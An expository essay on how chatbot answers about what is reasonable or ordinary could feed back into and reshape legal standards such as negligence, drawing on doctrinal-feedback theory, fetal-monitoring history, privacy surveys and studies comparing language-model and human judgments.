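# Feedback Loops in Which AI Judgments Reshape and Entrench the Standards They Measure

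## Legal standards that depend on what people ordinarily do and think

Under negligence law, people who injure others by failing to take reasonable care have to pay for the harm. Suppose a grocery store customer breaks a wrist slipping on a drink that had been on the floor for twenty minutes. No statute sets a time limit for cleaning up spills, so a jury has to decide whether twenty minutes was too long. *Ordinary, Reasonable Chatbots* (Patel, Wenger and Buccafusco, 2026) uses a similar spill to distinguish two questions jurors could ask. They could ask how long most stores take to clean up, which can be measured, or how long a store should take, which can't be settled by measuring what stores do.

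If the store's duty to its customers depends even partly on ordinary conduct, then anything that changes that conduct, or people's beliefs about it, can change the duty. People can now ask what is ordinary from chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, which run on large language models. A store manager can ask how often to check the floor. The injured customer, a lawyer or a judge can ask whether twenty minutes was too long. If enough of them act on the replies, real practice may drift toward the chatbot's description of it, and developers will then train the next model on records of that changed practice.

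### Rules, standards and the reasonable person

Lawyers distinguish rules, which state in advance exactly what counts as compliance, such as a speed limit of 45 miles per hour, from standards. An open-textured standard is a legal test in general words, such as "reasonable care" or "good faith", whose content judges and juries work out case by case. The legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart thought standards suited areas where cases differ in important ways that legislators cannot foresee. John Gardner, a later philosopher of law, added that a standard lets the decision-maker weigh all the ordinary reasons in a case but gives people less guidance beforehand, as Tobia, Hannikainen and colleagues recount in *The Nature of Reasonableness*. A manager who knows only that the cleaning must be "reasonable" has to guess what that requires, and people in that position look for advice.

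Courts usually apply the standard through an imagined figure, the reasonable person. *The Empirical Reasonable Person* (Jaeger, 2021) recounts *Vaughan v. Menlove* (1837), the English case that lawyers most often cite as the figure's origin. Menlove built a haystack near the edge of his land and left it in a dangerous state despite repeated warnings. It caught fire and burned down his neighbor's cottages. Menlove argued that he had done his best with the poor judgment he had, but the court held him to the caution of "a man of ordinary prudence".

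Scholars have long argued about who the reasonable man is. On one account he is the typical person, so reasonable conduct is roughly what most people in the community do. Many American jury instructions fit this reading because they mix "reasonable" with "ordinary". But a whole community can be careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about tugboats that went to sea without working radios, Judge Learned Hand accepted that reasonable prudence is usually common prudence, but held that an entire trade may lag behind what prudence requires and that courts ultimately decide what is required.

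Other scholars take the reasonable person to be an ideal, defined by a principle whatever people actually do. The best-known version is a formula that Hand himself proposed in 1947. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of an accident without it, and L the loss if the accident happens. If an extra floor check costs $5 and prevents $8 of expected injury, a store that skips it is negligent, even if every store in the country skips it too. Rival versions start from equal freedom or from fairness in the risks that people impose on one another. The UK Supreme Court has also refused to look to actual behavior: it held in 2014 that testimony from real people about how they would have acted is beside the point.

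A mixed account puts the reasonable between the typical and the ideal, and most of the evidence on lay judgment supports it. In a 2018 study that Tobia and colleagues describe, Kevin Tobia asked separate groups of Americans for the average, the ideal and the reasonable amount of various things. For unexpected costs on a $10,000 building project, the mean answers were $2,500 for the average, $1,300 for the ideal and $1,700 for the legally reasonable. The later study used the same design in ten countries with 2,351 participants. In nine of them, the median "reasonable" answer fell between the average and the ideal, or equaled one of the two, on at least 85% of the questions. Excluding ties lowers that share, but it still exceeded half in eight countries. In India, the share was 30% with ties and zero without. The Indian answers were odd in other ways too (participants put the ideal share of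 bullied schoolchildren above the average share), so they are hard to interpret.

Jaeger had 99 American adults play jurors in four invented cases in which a company had skipped a precaution that would have prevented an injury. Jaeger told them that either 10% or 90% of others in the company's position would have taken the precaution, and also whether it was worth its cost under Hand's formula. Participants found negligence 77% of the time when 90% of others would have taken the precaution, and 49% of the time when 10% would have. The cost information made no significant difference, even in a second experiment with far starker costs. A third experiment varied the percentage in five steps from 0 to 90, and findings of negligence seemed to rise fairly steadily with it, with no jump at the halfway mark.

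In the first experiment, 42% of jurors found negligence even when custom and cost both favored the company, so custom did not fully determine their judgments. Jaeger also acknowledges that real jurors seldom receive a clear percentage. But a chatbot that says without qualification what most people would do gives nearly the same kind of information Jaeger provided, so the result is more relevant to chatbots than it was to courtrooms in 2021.

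Normality also affects how people imagine the reasonable person. Wu, Zhang and Gerstenberg, in *How to make a reasonable person*, gave participants eleven stories of harm, each with fifteen facts about the defendant. Participants who were asked what would also be true of a reasonable person in the same situation kept 59% of the facts. A separate group, asked what would be different, picked only 6%, nearly all of them things the defendant had done. Each extra point on a seven-point scale of normality multiplied the odds of keeping a fact by about 3.7. People seem to start from the defendant and change what strikes them as abnormal and within the defendant's control, so if their sense of what is normal changes, the reasonable person they imagine will change too.

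### Which standards a measurement can move

A crude formula makes the dependence plain. Write the mixed account as

reasonable = w × typical + (1 − w) × ideal,

where w, between 0 and 1, is the weight on what people ordinarily do. The building-cost answers fit w = 1/3, since a third of $2,500 plus two thirds of $1,300 is $1,700. (Nothing in the data suggests that w is the same for every question.) Now suppose people come to believe that the typical overrun is $1,900. With the ideal unchanged, the reasonable overrun drops to $1,500. The belief need not be true to have this effect. Conduct can also change in fact, if builders who hear the lower figure start keeping to it.

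When w is zero, neither kind of change matters. American antitrust law, which bans "unreasonable" restraints of trade, comes close to this case. Patel and colleagues point out that "unreasonable" there does not necessarily reflect how anyone behaves or what ordinary citizens think of competition. A chatbot might persuade a judge by argument to adopt a different economic theory, but a report of what most people do or think would give the judge no reason to change theories. Measuring what people do or think and publishing the result can itself change a standard only if the standard depends partly on those facts.

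How many standards have a descriptive part is disputed, but the idea has wide support among American experts. In a survey of more than 600 law professors cited by Tobia and colleagues, 84% accepted or leaned toward the view that what is ordinary or customary should inform what counts as reasonable. The figure was 70% for what is good or just and 40% for what is efficient. The descriptive part can also be about what people think instead of what they do. The Dutch Civil Code requires judges deciding what is reasonable and fair to take account of views generally held in the Netherlands.

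Several standards outside negligence have the same structure:

- Courts that follow ordinary meaning read a legal text as an ordinary speaker would, and Chief Justice John Roberts once suggested from the bench that a poll of 100 such speakers might be the most useful way to settle it.
- In American obscenity law, jurors judge sexual material partly by the "contemporary community standards" of the average person.
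- Under the doctrine of trade custom, judges read into a contract the practices that people in that line of business regularly follow.

### How a language model comes to give such judgments

Developers first train a language model to predict the next word, or piece of a word, in a very large body of text, by adjusting the model's internal numbers, called parameters, until it predicts well. Arbel (2025), in *The Generative Reasonable Person*, notes that one version of Meta's Llama 3 has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 15 trillion words and pieces of words, over 200 for each parameter. The model could not have memorized all that text, so training forces it to compress what it reads into mostly general patterns. These include the ways people talk about careful and careless behavior in court opinions, news reports, advice columns and arguments on internet forums.

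Developers then post-train the model, shaping its answers with examples, ratings from people or other AI systems, and written principles. Arbel argues that both training stages favor majority views, because learning common patterns improves predictions and because developers tune the answers to what people in general prefer. This tendency is useful for estimating what an ordinary person thinks, but it may leave out minority views.

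A model's training text ends at a date called the training cutoff. A chatbot can search the web for newer pages, but the patterns it learned in training don't change until developers train the model again. As social norms change, an older model still reflects the earlier ones, which Arbel calls "value drift".

A model judgment is a model's answer to whether some conduct, reading or belief is reasonable, ordinary or acceptable. An independent judgment is what people would think of a case if no model judgment had reached them, directly or through others. Model judgments are useful as measurements only to the extent that they match independent judgments, and researchers have begun to test how well they do. Arbel is optimistic enough to propose that judges consult models as a kind of dictionary for reasonableness. The comparison is apt, but it also counts against the proposal, because people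 who look up a word tend to use it as the dictionary defines it, and people who consult a model may likewise adopt its view of what is reasonable.

### The loop in four steps

Feedback of this general kind is familiar in computer science. Baumann (2025), in *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, classifies loops between machine-learning systems and their surroundings, and explains how such loops can amplify a bias over time. A loop that runs through a legal standard has four steps. In the grocery case it might go like this:

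1. **A model measures the norm.** Stores check their floors anywhere from every fifteen minutes to every two hours. Asked what is reasonable, a popular chatbot answers "every thirty minutes".
2. **People adjust to the measurement.** Managers write thirty minutes into their staff manuals, and customers come to expect it.
3. **Litigants and courts act on it.** A lawyer for an injured customer argues that a store with hourly checks fell below ordinary practice, the jury agrees, and later litigants cite the case.
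4. **The results enter later training data.** Developers collect the manuals, the court opinions and the online discussion, and the next model learns from text in which thirty minutes is more common than before.

Parts of this feedback loop are older than AI. Law professor James Gibson used the term "doctrinal feedback" for a process in which people overcomply with a vague standard and their caution then becomes part of the law. A chatbot adds a single source that many people consult at once, and their behavior then feeds back into that source.

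The loop can also be weak. If conduct moves half as far as the model's answer, courts half as far as conduct, and the training data half as far as the courts, the training data moves only an eighth as far as the model's answer did. People's conduct and writing also affect the training data directly, without a lawsuit.

### Homogenize, freeze and shift

Such a loop could affect a standard in three ways, which discussions of AI and social norms often fail to distinguish. One is homogenization, in which the judgments of different people or courts become more alike, whether or not the average changes. When Patel and colleagues asked twenty-six models how many hours' notice a landlord should give before entering a tenant's home, nearly every answer was 24, while people's answers varied far more. If landlords all followed the models, they would nearly all give the same notice.

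A model freezes a standard when it slows or stops a change that would otherwise have happened. For example, more tenants might start working from home and come to want longer notice, while landlords keep following a model that was trained on older text and still gives the same answers. A model shifts a standard when it causes a change that would not otherwise have happened, as when a chatbot advises every landlord to add twelve hours of notice to be safe.

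Five imaginary landlords show that each effect can occur without the other two. The numbers are hours of notice.

| Effect | Without the model | With the model |
|---|---|---|
| Homogenize only | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 | 24, 24, 24, 24, 24 |
| Freeze only | 24, 30, 36, 42, 48, up from 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 |
| Shift only | 12, 18, 24, 30, 36 | 24, 30, 36, 42, 48 |

In the top row, the spread disappears and the average stays at 24. In the middle row, tenants' new expectations would have raised every figure by twelve hours, but a chatbot that reassures each landlord about existing practice keeps all five figures where they were. In the bottom row, every figure rises by the same amount, so the average rises and the spread stays the same. Real cases would probably mix these effects. Freezing, the effect in the middle row, bears most directly on value lock-in, the worry that a single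 set of values could become so dominant and persistent that later change is very hard.

The effects also differ in how easy they are to detect. A researcher can detect homogenization fairly directly, by comparing how much people disagree before and after they start consulting a model. Freezing and shifting are harder to detect, because the researcher would have to know how the standard would have changed if people had judged independently. If a notice period has stayed at 24 hours for ten years, it might be frozen, or tenants might have been content with it. To distinguish these explanations, researchers would need people whose judgments models haven't influenced, and few remain once nearly everyone consults a model or talks to people who do.

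## How cautious behavior raised legal standards before AI

The loop in the grocery example can occur without a chatbot. Gibson (2008), in *Doctrinal Feedback and (Un)Reasonable Care*, proposed a general model of how overcompliance becomes law and looked for it in American medicine, where both the caution and the lawsuits have long been documented.

### From an extra test to a legal duty

Gibson starts with a doctor examining a swollen lymph node. After a physical examination and x-rays, she is nearly certain that it is only infected and that the patient should take antibiotics and come back in a few weeks. But there is a small chance it is cancer, and if she is wrong, a jury might blame her. So she orders an ultrasound that she thinks is a waste of money.

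One doctor's needless ultrasound doesn't change the legal standard. But if enough of her colleagues share her worry about being sued, most doctors will end up ordering one, and courts will come to expect it of an ordinary careful doctor. A doctor who skips the ultrasound then risks losing a lawsuit. Ordering it also no longer gives the first doctor a margin of safety, because it is now the least she can do. The next time she sees a swollen node, she orders a biopsy as well, which starts the same process for biopsies.

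This can't fully explain negligence law. If it did, Gibson says, "we would all be wearing bubble wrap and driving two miles per hour." He therefore sets two conditions. Courts must define the standard at least partly by what people do, and people must consistently deviate from what the standard requires.

Speed limits show why a standard drifts only if it depends on people's behavior and that behavior consistently departs from it. A limit of 55 miles per hour stays at 55 even when everyone drives 70, because it doesn't depend on the traffic. Suppose the sign instead reset each day to the average speed of the past 24 hours. If drivers kept two miles per hour under the limit, because they didn't trust the police radar and couldn't afford another ticket, it would fall from 55 on Monday to 53 on Tuesday and 51 on Wednesday. If they habitually sped, it would rise. If they drove at the posted speed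 on average, it would stay the same, even though it still depended on their behavior. A law that only requires "safe" driving falls between these two cases, because a court would judge safety partly by how fast others drive and partly by studies of speed and accidents. Traffic can move that standard too, but the studies limit the change.

### When vagueness makes people too careful

Vagueness alone could make people more cautious or less. A driver who doubts the radar might slow down to be safe or speed up, hoping to get away with it. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, worked out which effect is stronger for someone who cares only about expected costs and benefits.

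Let x measure how risky a person's conduct is, B(x) what the person gains from it, and L(x) the harm that others can expect. The person doesn't know where a court will draw the line, only the probability F(x) that conduct this risky will fall on the wrong side of it. A person on the wrong side pays for the whole harm, so the expected net benefit is

P(x) = B(x) − F(x)L(x).

Call the socially best level of risk x\*. At that level a little more risk would gain the person exactly as much as it would cost everyone else. The person's own incentive there is

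dP/dx = [1 − F(x\*)]L′(x\*) − F′(x\*)L(x\*),

where the prime marks a rate of change. The first term pulls toward carelessness, because there is some chance that the person will never pay for the added harm. The second pulls toward caution, because a little more care lowers the chance of having to pay for any of it. If the second term is larger, people overcomply, and if the first is larger, they undercomply.

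Suppose a store expects $100 of customer injuries a month and has a 50% chance of having to pay for them, so its expected liability is $50. An extra round of floor checks would cost $10 and prevent $8 of injuries, so it isn't worth doing. But if the checks also cut the chance of liability to 40%, expected liability drops to 40% of $92, or $36.80. The store will run them, because it spends $10 to save $13.20. If the checks only cut the chance to 49%, the store saves just $4.92. It would then refuse them even at a price of $6, although they would prevent $8 of injuries.

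Calfee and Craswell show that people may well overcomply when they are unsure what standard a court will apply, even if the possible standards lie symmetrically around the right one. Undercompliance is more likely when proper care would reduce the risk almost to zero, because people then face little liability. Dislike of risk makes people more cautious. The incentive to overcomply disappears, however, if courts hold people liable only for the harm beyond what a careful person would have caused.

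Calfee and Craswell suggest that courts could offset overcompliance by setting the official standard a little low. Gibson answers that if the standard follows practice, this would work only for a while, because people would overcomply with the lower standard too and gradually push the standard back up.

### Electronic fetal monitoring

American medicine meets both of Gibson's conditions unusually well. In malpractice cases courts define reasonable care almost entirely by what doctors customarily do. One federal appeals court even approved keeping out evidence about whether a treatment worked, on the ground that the only issue was whether it departed from accepted practice. Doctors, for their part, have plenty of reasons to do too much. Insurers usually pay for the extra test, and the doctor often earns a fee from it. Doctors also overestimate their chances of being sued by a factor of three.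 In one survey of six specialties that Gibson cites, more than nine in ten said they sometimes or often practiced defensive medicine, meaning care they gave out of fear of lawsuits and not for the patient's sake. (Doctors who resent malpractice suits may exaggerate in such surveys, but studies using other methods also find the practice.)

His main example is the electronic fetal monitor, which continuously records a baby's heart rate during labor. The older method was to listen at intervals with a stethoscope. Obstetricians believed that an abnormal rate signaled a lack of oxygen, and that a quick delivery, usually by cesarean section, could prevent brain damage. American hospitals had about 1,000 monitors in 1972, and by 1976 nearly every teaching hospital owned one. Doctors used them in 43% of births in 1980, 62% in 1988, almost 75% in 1992 and 85% in 2002.

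Trials of fetal monitors began after the machines had spread. The researcher who ran the first randomized trial, in 1976, wanted data to persuade reluctant mothers and was surprised to find that monitoring did not improve outcomes. Nearly every later study found that it prevents death and lasting injury no better than a stethoscope. Two studies led by the same researcher found fewer deaths with monitoring, but other specialists criticized the design of one, and the other's result would have lost statistical significance with one fewer death in the comparison group. Monitoring seems to reduce seizures in newborns, though early follow-ups suggested that these seizures do no lasting harm.

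Fetal monitoring reliably leads to more surgery. Cesareans rose from 5% of American births before the monitor to almost 25%, partly for other reasons, while the rate of cerebral palsy in babies born at term stayed at one or two per thousand. One careful study of cerebral palsy estimated, on conservative assumptions, that obstetricians would perform 2,324 unnecessary interventions for every one that might help.

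Courts and juries treated the fetal monitor as part of proper care. An Oklahoma jury gave the largest malpractice award in the state's history against a doctor who had not used one at a birth in 1978. By 1987 medical writers were calling it the generally accepted standard of care. Professional bodies told obstetricians for years that the stethoscope was an acceptable alternative, with little effect. Even doctors who publicly defended the stethoscope admitted that they would keep using the monitor. Virginia compensates families for certain birth injuries regardless of fault, and if there is no monitor recording, its law presumes that the baby was in distress unless someone proves otherwise.

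Gibson is cautious about attributing the monitor's early adoption to the law. The monitor arrived during a surge in malpractice claims, but obstetricians sincerely expected it to save lives, manufacturers promoted it, and *Life* magazine ran admiring photographs in 1969. Doctors who bought it because they believed in it weren't practicing defensive medicine. The case for a legal cause is much stronger after the clinical trials, when use kept growing even though belief in the benefits should have faded. A committee of the Institute of Medicine, which advises the American government on health, reviewed the evidence and concluded that fear of liability was at least partly responsible.

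The example is weaker evidence that caution keeps raising the standard indefinitely. Gibson looked for further precautions that obstetricians might have added to the monitor and found several candidates, such as sensors that measure the oxygen in the baby's blood. None had spread through ordinary practice by 2008, and researchers had become more careful about testing devices first. On this record, the standard shifted once, with the law as a secondary cause, and then stayed there despite the evidence against it.

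### Copyright licenses

Gibson had made a parallel argument about copyright a year earlier. American law allows some copying without permission as "fair use", but the test is vague. Suppose a documentary maker films a kitchen where a radio happens to be playing a song. The few seconds of music might well be fair use, but a lawsuit could ruin the film and a license might cost only a few hundred dollars, so she pays. When enough filmmakers pay, a market for such licenses exists. Courts consider whether the copyright owner could have sold a license when they decide whether a use is fair, so a use that was once free now looks like a lost sale, and the owner's rights have grown without any change in the statute.

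Calfee and Craswell's model assumes that people can choose a little more or a little less care, so it doesn't fit this case, where a filmmaker either buys the license or doesn't. Gibson instead attributes the excess licensing to risk aversion. His copyright example also shows that the feedback can arise whenever a legal test depends on what people in the field do, even if the test doesn't refer to a reasonable person.

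### Why most standards don't run away

Outside medicine, courts usually follow Hand's opinion in *The T.J. Hooper*, the tugboat case, and treat custom as evidence, often strong, that a judge or jury can override. This approach matches the law in the speed-limit example that requires "safe" driving and uses the accident studies to judge what is safe.

*The T.J. Hooper* protects better against customs that become too lax than against customs that become too cautious. Hand was dealing with a trade that did too little. If everyone in a trade does too much, the defendant has to persuade a jury that a prudent person would have done less than nearly all of the defendant's peers, and Gibson doubts that juries would accept this without compelling proof. The best-known case in which a court overrode medical custom, *Helling v. Carey* (1974), also raised the standard. The Washington Supreme Court held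 an eye doctor liable for not giving a patient under forty a glaucoma test, although experts on both sides agreed that the profession didn't require it and only about one such patient in 25,000 has the disease.

Cost probably limits caution more dependably. A store that doubles its floor checks pays the extra wages itself, whereas an insurer pays for the ultrasound a doctor orders. People also differ in temperament, and where some are timid and others reckless, their departures from the standard may never add up to a new custom. Doctors watch one another unusually closely, and Gibson thinks the customs behind slip-and-fall cases, which come from many unconnected businesses, are less prone to feedback.

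### Privacy expectations after a Supreme Court ruling

Gibson also speculated about a loop that would weaken a right. The Fourth Amendment to the U.S. Constitution restricts police searches, and since *Katz v. United States* (1967) its protection has depended on whether a person has a "reasonable expectation of privacy". If people get used to aggressive police searches, they will expect less privacy, and courts may then allow more searches. Judges and scholars have long worried about a shorter loop, in which people expect whatever privacy the courts last said they had. The Supreme Court imagined the government announcing on television that police could enter any home without a warrant, after which nobody would expect privacy at home.

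Kugler and Strahilevitz, in *The Myth of Fourth Amendment Circularity*, tested whether rulings move expectations in this way. In June 2014 the Court unanimously held in *Riley v. California* that police generally need a warrant to search the phone of someone they have arrested. The decision was clear and surprising, and it led the evening news on two of the three big television networks. Kugler and Strahilevitz surveyed about 700 American adults two weeks before the ruling, about 750 a week after it, about 1,400 after one year and about 1,300 after two. Participants' answers about eight ways police might search an arrested person's phone gave a score from 1 to 5, with higher scores meaning they expected more privacy.

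| Survey | Expected phone privacy (1–5) | Share of phone searches thought to need a warrant |
|---|---|---|
| Two weeks before | 2.79 | 66% |
| One week after | 3.00 | 72% |
| One year after | 2.74 | 66% |
| Two years after | 2.78 | 65% |

The change was small and disappeared within a year. It came entirely from the 40% of participants in the second survey who said they had heard of the ruling. They scored 3.19, against 2.88 for the rest, who did not differ reliably from the people surveyed before the ruling. Expectations about searches of cars and bodies didn't change, nor did views on satellite tracking, although lawyers thought the reasoning in *Riley* applied to tracking too.

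This is good evidence against the simple circle, but it does little to refute Gibson's version. Gibson was asking what happens when people live with a practice for years, whereas Kugler and Strahilevitz measured what happens when a court announces a rule. *Riley* also expanded privacy, and Kugler and Strahilevitz acknowledge that a ruling for the police would have been a stronger test because public opinion would have had more room to move. Over the two years, their data also show some drift that no ruling explains, as people came to think it less intrusive for police to switch on a laptop's camera remotely (the score fell from 4.03 to 3.75). Donelson (2021), in *The Real Problem with Katz Circularity*, similarly objects that the real worry is broader. It covers any case in which courts withhold protection because expectations have improperly fallen, and a survey about one ruling can't settle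 that.

At the end of the three later surveys, Kugler and Strahilevitz told participants what the Court had decided and asked the phone questions again. Among people who hadn't known of the ruling, the score rose from 2.83 to 3.67, about four times the change that news coverage had produced in the public as a whole. Kugler and Strahilevitz discount this increase, reasonably for their purposes, because people who have just read a statement tend to repeat it.

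### What the older cases predict for language models

Gibson's second condition implies that a model which describes ordinary practice accurately shouldn't move the average, though it may pull unusual people toward it. A model that consistently recommends more care than people take could start a ratchet, as the nervous doctors did. The model's errors don't have to lean toward caution in general. If a thousand store managers guess separately how often to check the floor, their mistakes partly cancel, but if they all ask the same chatbot, they all get the same mistake and lose the diversity that Gibson relied on to prevent a new custom. Businesses with no connection to one another could then follow the same practices, as members of a close-knit profession do.

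The effect should still vary widely between areas of law. It should be largest where courts defer to custom and someone else pays for the caution, as in medicine. It should be smaller for a grocery store, which pays for its own floor checks and may face a jury that finds the whole trade too careless.

Calfee and Craswell's analysis suggests that a confident answer may also reduce caution by making the standard seem less vague. A manager who would have guessed twenty minutes might read "every thirty minutes," do that, and feel safe. That would weaken the ratchet if courts honored the answer. There is little experience to go on. In the 1990s, Maine let doctors defend themselves in court by showing they had followed official guidelines, partly to discourage defensive medicine. About 400 doctors joined, but the program ended after five years without a single claim, so nobody learned whether firm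 advice backed by law makes people less cautious.

The privacy surveys suggest that the effect of a single prominent announcement fades quickly. A chatbot, by contrast, gives advice while a person is deciding, and gives it again the next time the person asks. That person is more like Kugler and Strahilevitz's respondents at the end of the survey, who had just read the ruling, than like someone who heard about it on the news a week earlier. Repeating what one has just read, which they dismissed as an echo, might be most of the effect in practice, since a manager who merely repeats the chatbot's answer in the staff manual still changes the store's conduct.

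Finally, the history of the fetal monitor suggests that correcting a model may not reverse its effect on legal standards. Suppose developers learn that checking floors every thirty minutes prevents no more falls than checking every hour, and the next version of the chatbot recommends hourly checks. A store that follows this advice will be the only one in town checking hourly, and a customer who slips there can cite the other stores' more frequent checks as evidence of negligence.

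## How language models measure reasonableness, and where they err

An accurate report of ordinary practice would leave the average unchanged. Whether the loop moves a standard therefore depends partly on how a model's answers differ from people's independent judgments. Researchers have started to measure that difference by asking models and people the same questions.

### Running an experiment on a model

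Asking a model to define negligence reveals little, because models are trained on court opinions and law textbooks and a good definition shows only that the model can repeat one. Testing a model on an invented case avoids that problem, but models readily pick up on what a questioner seems to want. A researcher who shows a model two versions of an accident that differ only in the price of a precaution has practically told it that price should matter.

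Arbel deals with both problems through "silicon randomized controlled trials", which copy the design of a psychology experiment:

1. The researcher opens a new session with the model for every participant the experiment needs. Sessions run through a developer's programming interface keep no memory of one another.
2. Each session gets a character to play. One is Mary Alvarez, a married 61-year-old homeowner with a high school education who leans Democratic.
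3. A random draw decides which version of a story the session reads. It never sees the other version, so it can't work out what the researcher changed.
4. The researcher compares the average answers to the two versions. If they differ in the same direction as people's answers did, the model counts as aligned with people on that point, even if its scores run higher or lower than theirs.

The design also calls for stories that are new to the model, but Arbel reran experiments that legal scholars had published in 2020 and 2021. Models released in 2025 may well have been trained on those studies, including their results, and Arbel concedes that some leakage is possible.

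A thousand sessions with one model are like a thousand readings from one instrument, not a survey of a thousand people. They give a precise estimate of how that model judges, but they don't show whether its judgments are right. For a claim about models in general, the relevant sample size is the number of models. Arbel used seven in one experiment and eight in the other two.

### Negligence, consent and hidden fees

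Arbel began with Jaeger's four cases of companies that skipped a precaution. Seven models judged the cases while playing each of 99 characters, and then again without characters, for a planned total of 5,544 judgments. For both people and models, custom changed the judgment more than cost did. Arbel finds this telling because legal textbooks teach nearly the reverse, that custom is only evidence and the balance of cost and risk should decide. Custom ranked first for six of the seven models, all except Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro.

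The second experiment came from Roseanna Sommers, a legal scholar who had asked people about a customer who buys a product only to earn reward points and plans to give it to charity. In one version the clerk lies about the product, calling a camera a bicycle, and in the other the clerk lies about the points. People thought the lie about the points mattered more to the customer, but they also thought the customer who heard it had consented more. Under legal doctrine, that customer should have consented less, since a lie that matters more to the victim should do more to undermine consent. Seven of eight models rated the lie about the points as mattering more, and seven of eight rated consent as higher after it.

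| Change in the story | Rating | Effect on people | Effect on models with characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of others take the precaution instead of 10% | Negligence (21-point scale) | +4.98 | +9.71 |
| The precaution is worth its cost | Negligence (21-point scale) | +1.11 | +4.41 |
| The lie concerns the points instead of the product | How much it mattered (1–7) | +0.85 | +1.40 |
| The lie concerns the points instead of the product | How far the customer consented (1–7) | +1.04 | +0.35 |

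Every effect on the models goes in the same direction as the effect on people, but the sizes differ considerably. Jaeger couldn't distinguish the effect of cost on people from chance, but its effect on the models was clear. The models may have learned the textbook view too well, or Jaeger's 99 participants may have been too few to reveal a real effect. Arbel suggests a larger human study to find out which. The models also rated consent much lower than people did overall. Even after the lie about points, their average was 2.42 out of 7, against 4.72 for people. Arbel suspects that post-training lowered the models' ratings, but can't show it.

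The third experiment compared rating levels directly. In its scenario, a company promises a consumer that there is no fee, then charges $2.99 for every payment because the fine print allows it. In the original study, by Meirav Furth-Matzkin and Sommers, ordinary people rated the fee low on fairness, middling on the consumer's consent, and high on the chance that a court would enforce it. All eight models put the three ratings in that order. Arbel also compared the models with people with legal training, whom the original study had surveyed too. Five models were closer to laypeople and three to the legally trained group, a split that chance could easily produce.

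When Arbel ran the negligence cases without asking the model to play characters, the effect of cost rose from 4.41 points to 6.75, and the effect of custom fell from 9.71 to 8.50. A store manager who asks a chatbot a question doesn't tell it to play a 61-year-old homeowner, so the answer is probably closer to the textbook view of negligence.

Arbel concludes that models are better at identifying what tends to matter to people than at judging how much it matters. That may be enough for a lawyer deciding whether to stress custom or cost in front of a jury. It is less useful in the grocery case, where the manager wants a number of minutes and will put whatever number the model gives in the staff manual.

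### Asking for numbers

Patel and colleagues asked 26 models for numerical answers to 25 questions, putting each question to each model 20 times. About 250 people answered the same questions, and another 250 gave the ideal amounts instead. Patel and colleagues judge that the models did fairly well at a vague task, and on most questions the models' typical answers were reasonably close to people's. But on 19 of the 25, the models reliably leaned higher or lower than people, and some of the gaps were large.

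| Reasonable amount | Median answer, people | Median answer, models |
|---|---|---|
| Days the government may detain an immigrant before removal | 10 | 90 |
| Weeks a defendant waits for a criminal trial | 6 | 12 |
| Minutes a traffic stop should take | 12 | 15 |
| Share of a carmaker's profits spent on extra safety features | 15% | 5% |
| Months an employer can bar a former employee from joining competitors | 6 | 12 |

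Patel and colleagues see signs here that the models favor government and business, though they call the finding preliminary and plan to add more questions. Alternatively, the models may have been repeating legal rules. Federal immigration law gives the government 90 days to carry out a removal order, and several states' statutes set a 24-hour notice period for landlords, which matches the models' nearly unanimous answer. If so, answers that appear to reflect public opinion repeat numbers that legislators chose years ago.

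The carmaker question also complicates the prediction that chatbots will ratchet caution upward, because the models recommended only a third as much as people did there. A model that errs in this direction would lower the standard of care in a field where people already have a financial reason to follow the lower figure.

Patel and colleagues also measured the spread of answers using the median absolute deviation, the distance from the median within which half of all answers fall. For the price of a permit to demonstrate in a park, it was $75 for people and zero for models. For overruns on a $10,000 building contract, it was $500 for people and zero for models. The models came from six companies, so a user who seeks a second opinion from a rival chatbot may get the same number.

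The models' answers were usually, but not always, more tightly bunched than people's. Of the twenty-two questions for which Patel and colleagues list both figures, the models' answers were more tightly bunched on thirteen, equally bunched on four and more scattered on five. On immigrant detention, the models' figure was 60 days, against 8 for people.

Across all the questions, the models' answers were also slightly but consistently closer to those of men, white people, people over 44 and college graduates than to those of everyone else. Only three of the twenty-five questions, taken individually, showed a reliable difference between any of the human groups.

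### Majority patterns as evidence

*Majoritarian Signals* (Hacohen and Elkin-Koren, 2026) proposes that courts treat a model's preference for common patterns, which other scholars regard as a flaw, as evidence of what most people understand or expect. Models tend to reproduce what is frequent in their training data. Hacohen, Elkin-Koren and several co-workers had earlier shown this on a small scale by training an image generator from scratch on 10,000 pictures, each containing either two circles or ten. The 1,000 new pictures it generated had various numbers of circles, but most often two or ten. A model trained on a large part of what people have written should likewise favor what people commonly write, so its answers should provide information about common usage and belief.

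Hacohen and Elkin-Koren compare this information with the evidence courts use now, and they don't claim that it settles a case. Dictionaries go out of date, surveys may reach an unrepresentative group, and experts speculate. A model only has to add something to these sources. In a lawsuit, the other side can demand to know which model and prompt produced the answer and try to discredit it.

This argument is weakest where it infers what people do from what they write. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren themselves describe a program that collected facts from text and recorded people's eyes about 625 times as often as their spleens, because writers mention eyes more. They think newer models partly make up for such gaps by learning from context. That may be harder with reasonable care, because people rarely write about a floor check that found nothing. They write instead about accidents, lawsuits and safety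 advice, so a model trained on that text could easily present advice as what people actually do.

Post-training adds a further step between what the public considers reasonable and the answer a model gives. Hacohen and Elkin-Koren give the example of Google's Gemini, which drew Black Founding Fathers and an Asian pope after Google adjusted it to show more diversity. Those historical errors were obvious, but nobody would notice if an adjustment moved a model's answer for how much notice a landlord should reasonably give from 18 hours to 24.

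### When the same question gets different answers

Grimmelmann, Sobel and Stein argue in *Generative Misinterpretation* that language models aren't yet fit to help judges interpret legal texts, although a few judges have already consulted them. In their terms, a method has a reliability gap if repeating it gives different results, and an epistemic gap if it measures the wrong thing, as it would if scientists surveyed breakfast-cereal buyers to find the temperature of the sun.

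Grimmelmann and colleagues illustrate this unreliability with a prenuptial agreement that counted the length of a marriage up to the day either spouse filed for divorce. The wife had filed, withdrawn the filing, and filed again several years later, and millions of dollars depended on which filing counted. In an earlier article, Arbel and the contract scholar David Hoffman had asked an OpenAI model this question and looked at the probabilities it assigned to the next word. The model rated "second" more than 100 times as likely as "first". OpenAI later withdrew that model. When Grimmelmann and colleagues gave the same prompt to its successor, it rated "first" more than twice as likely as "second".

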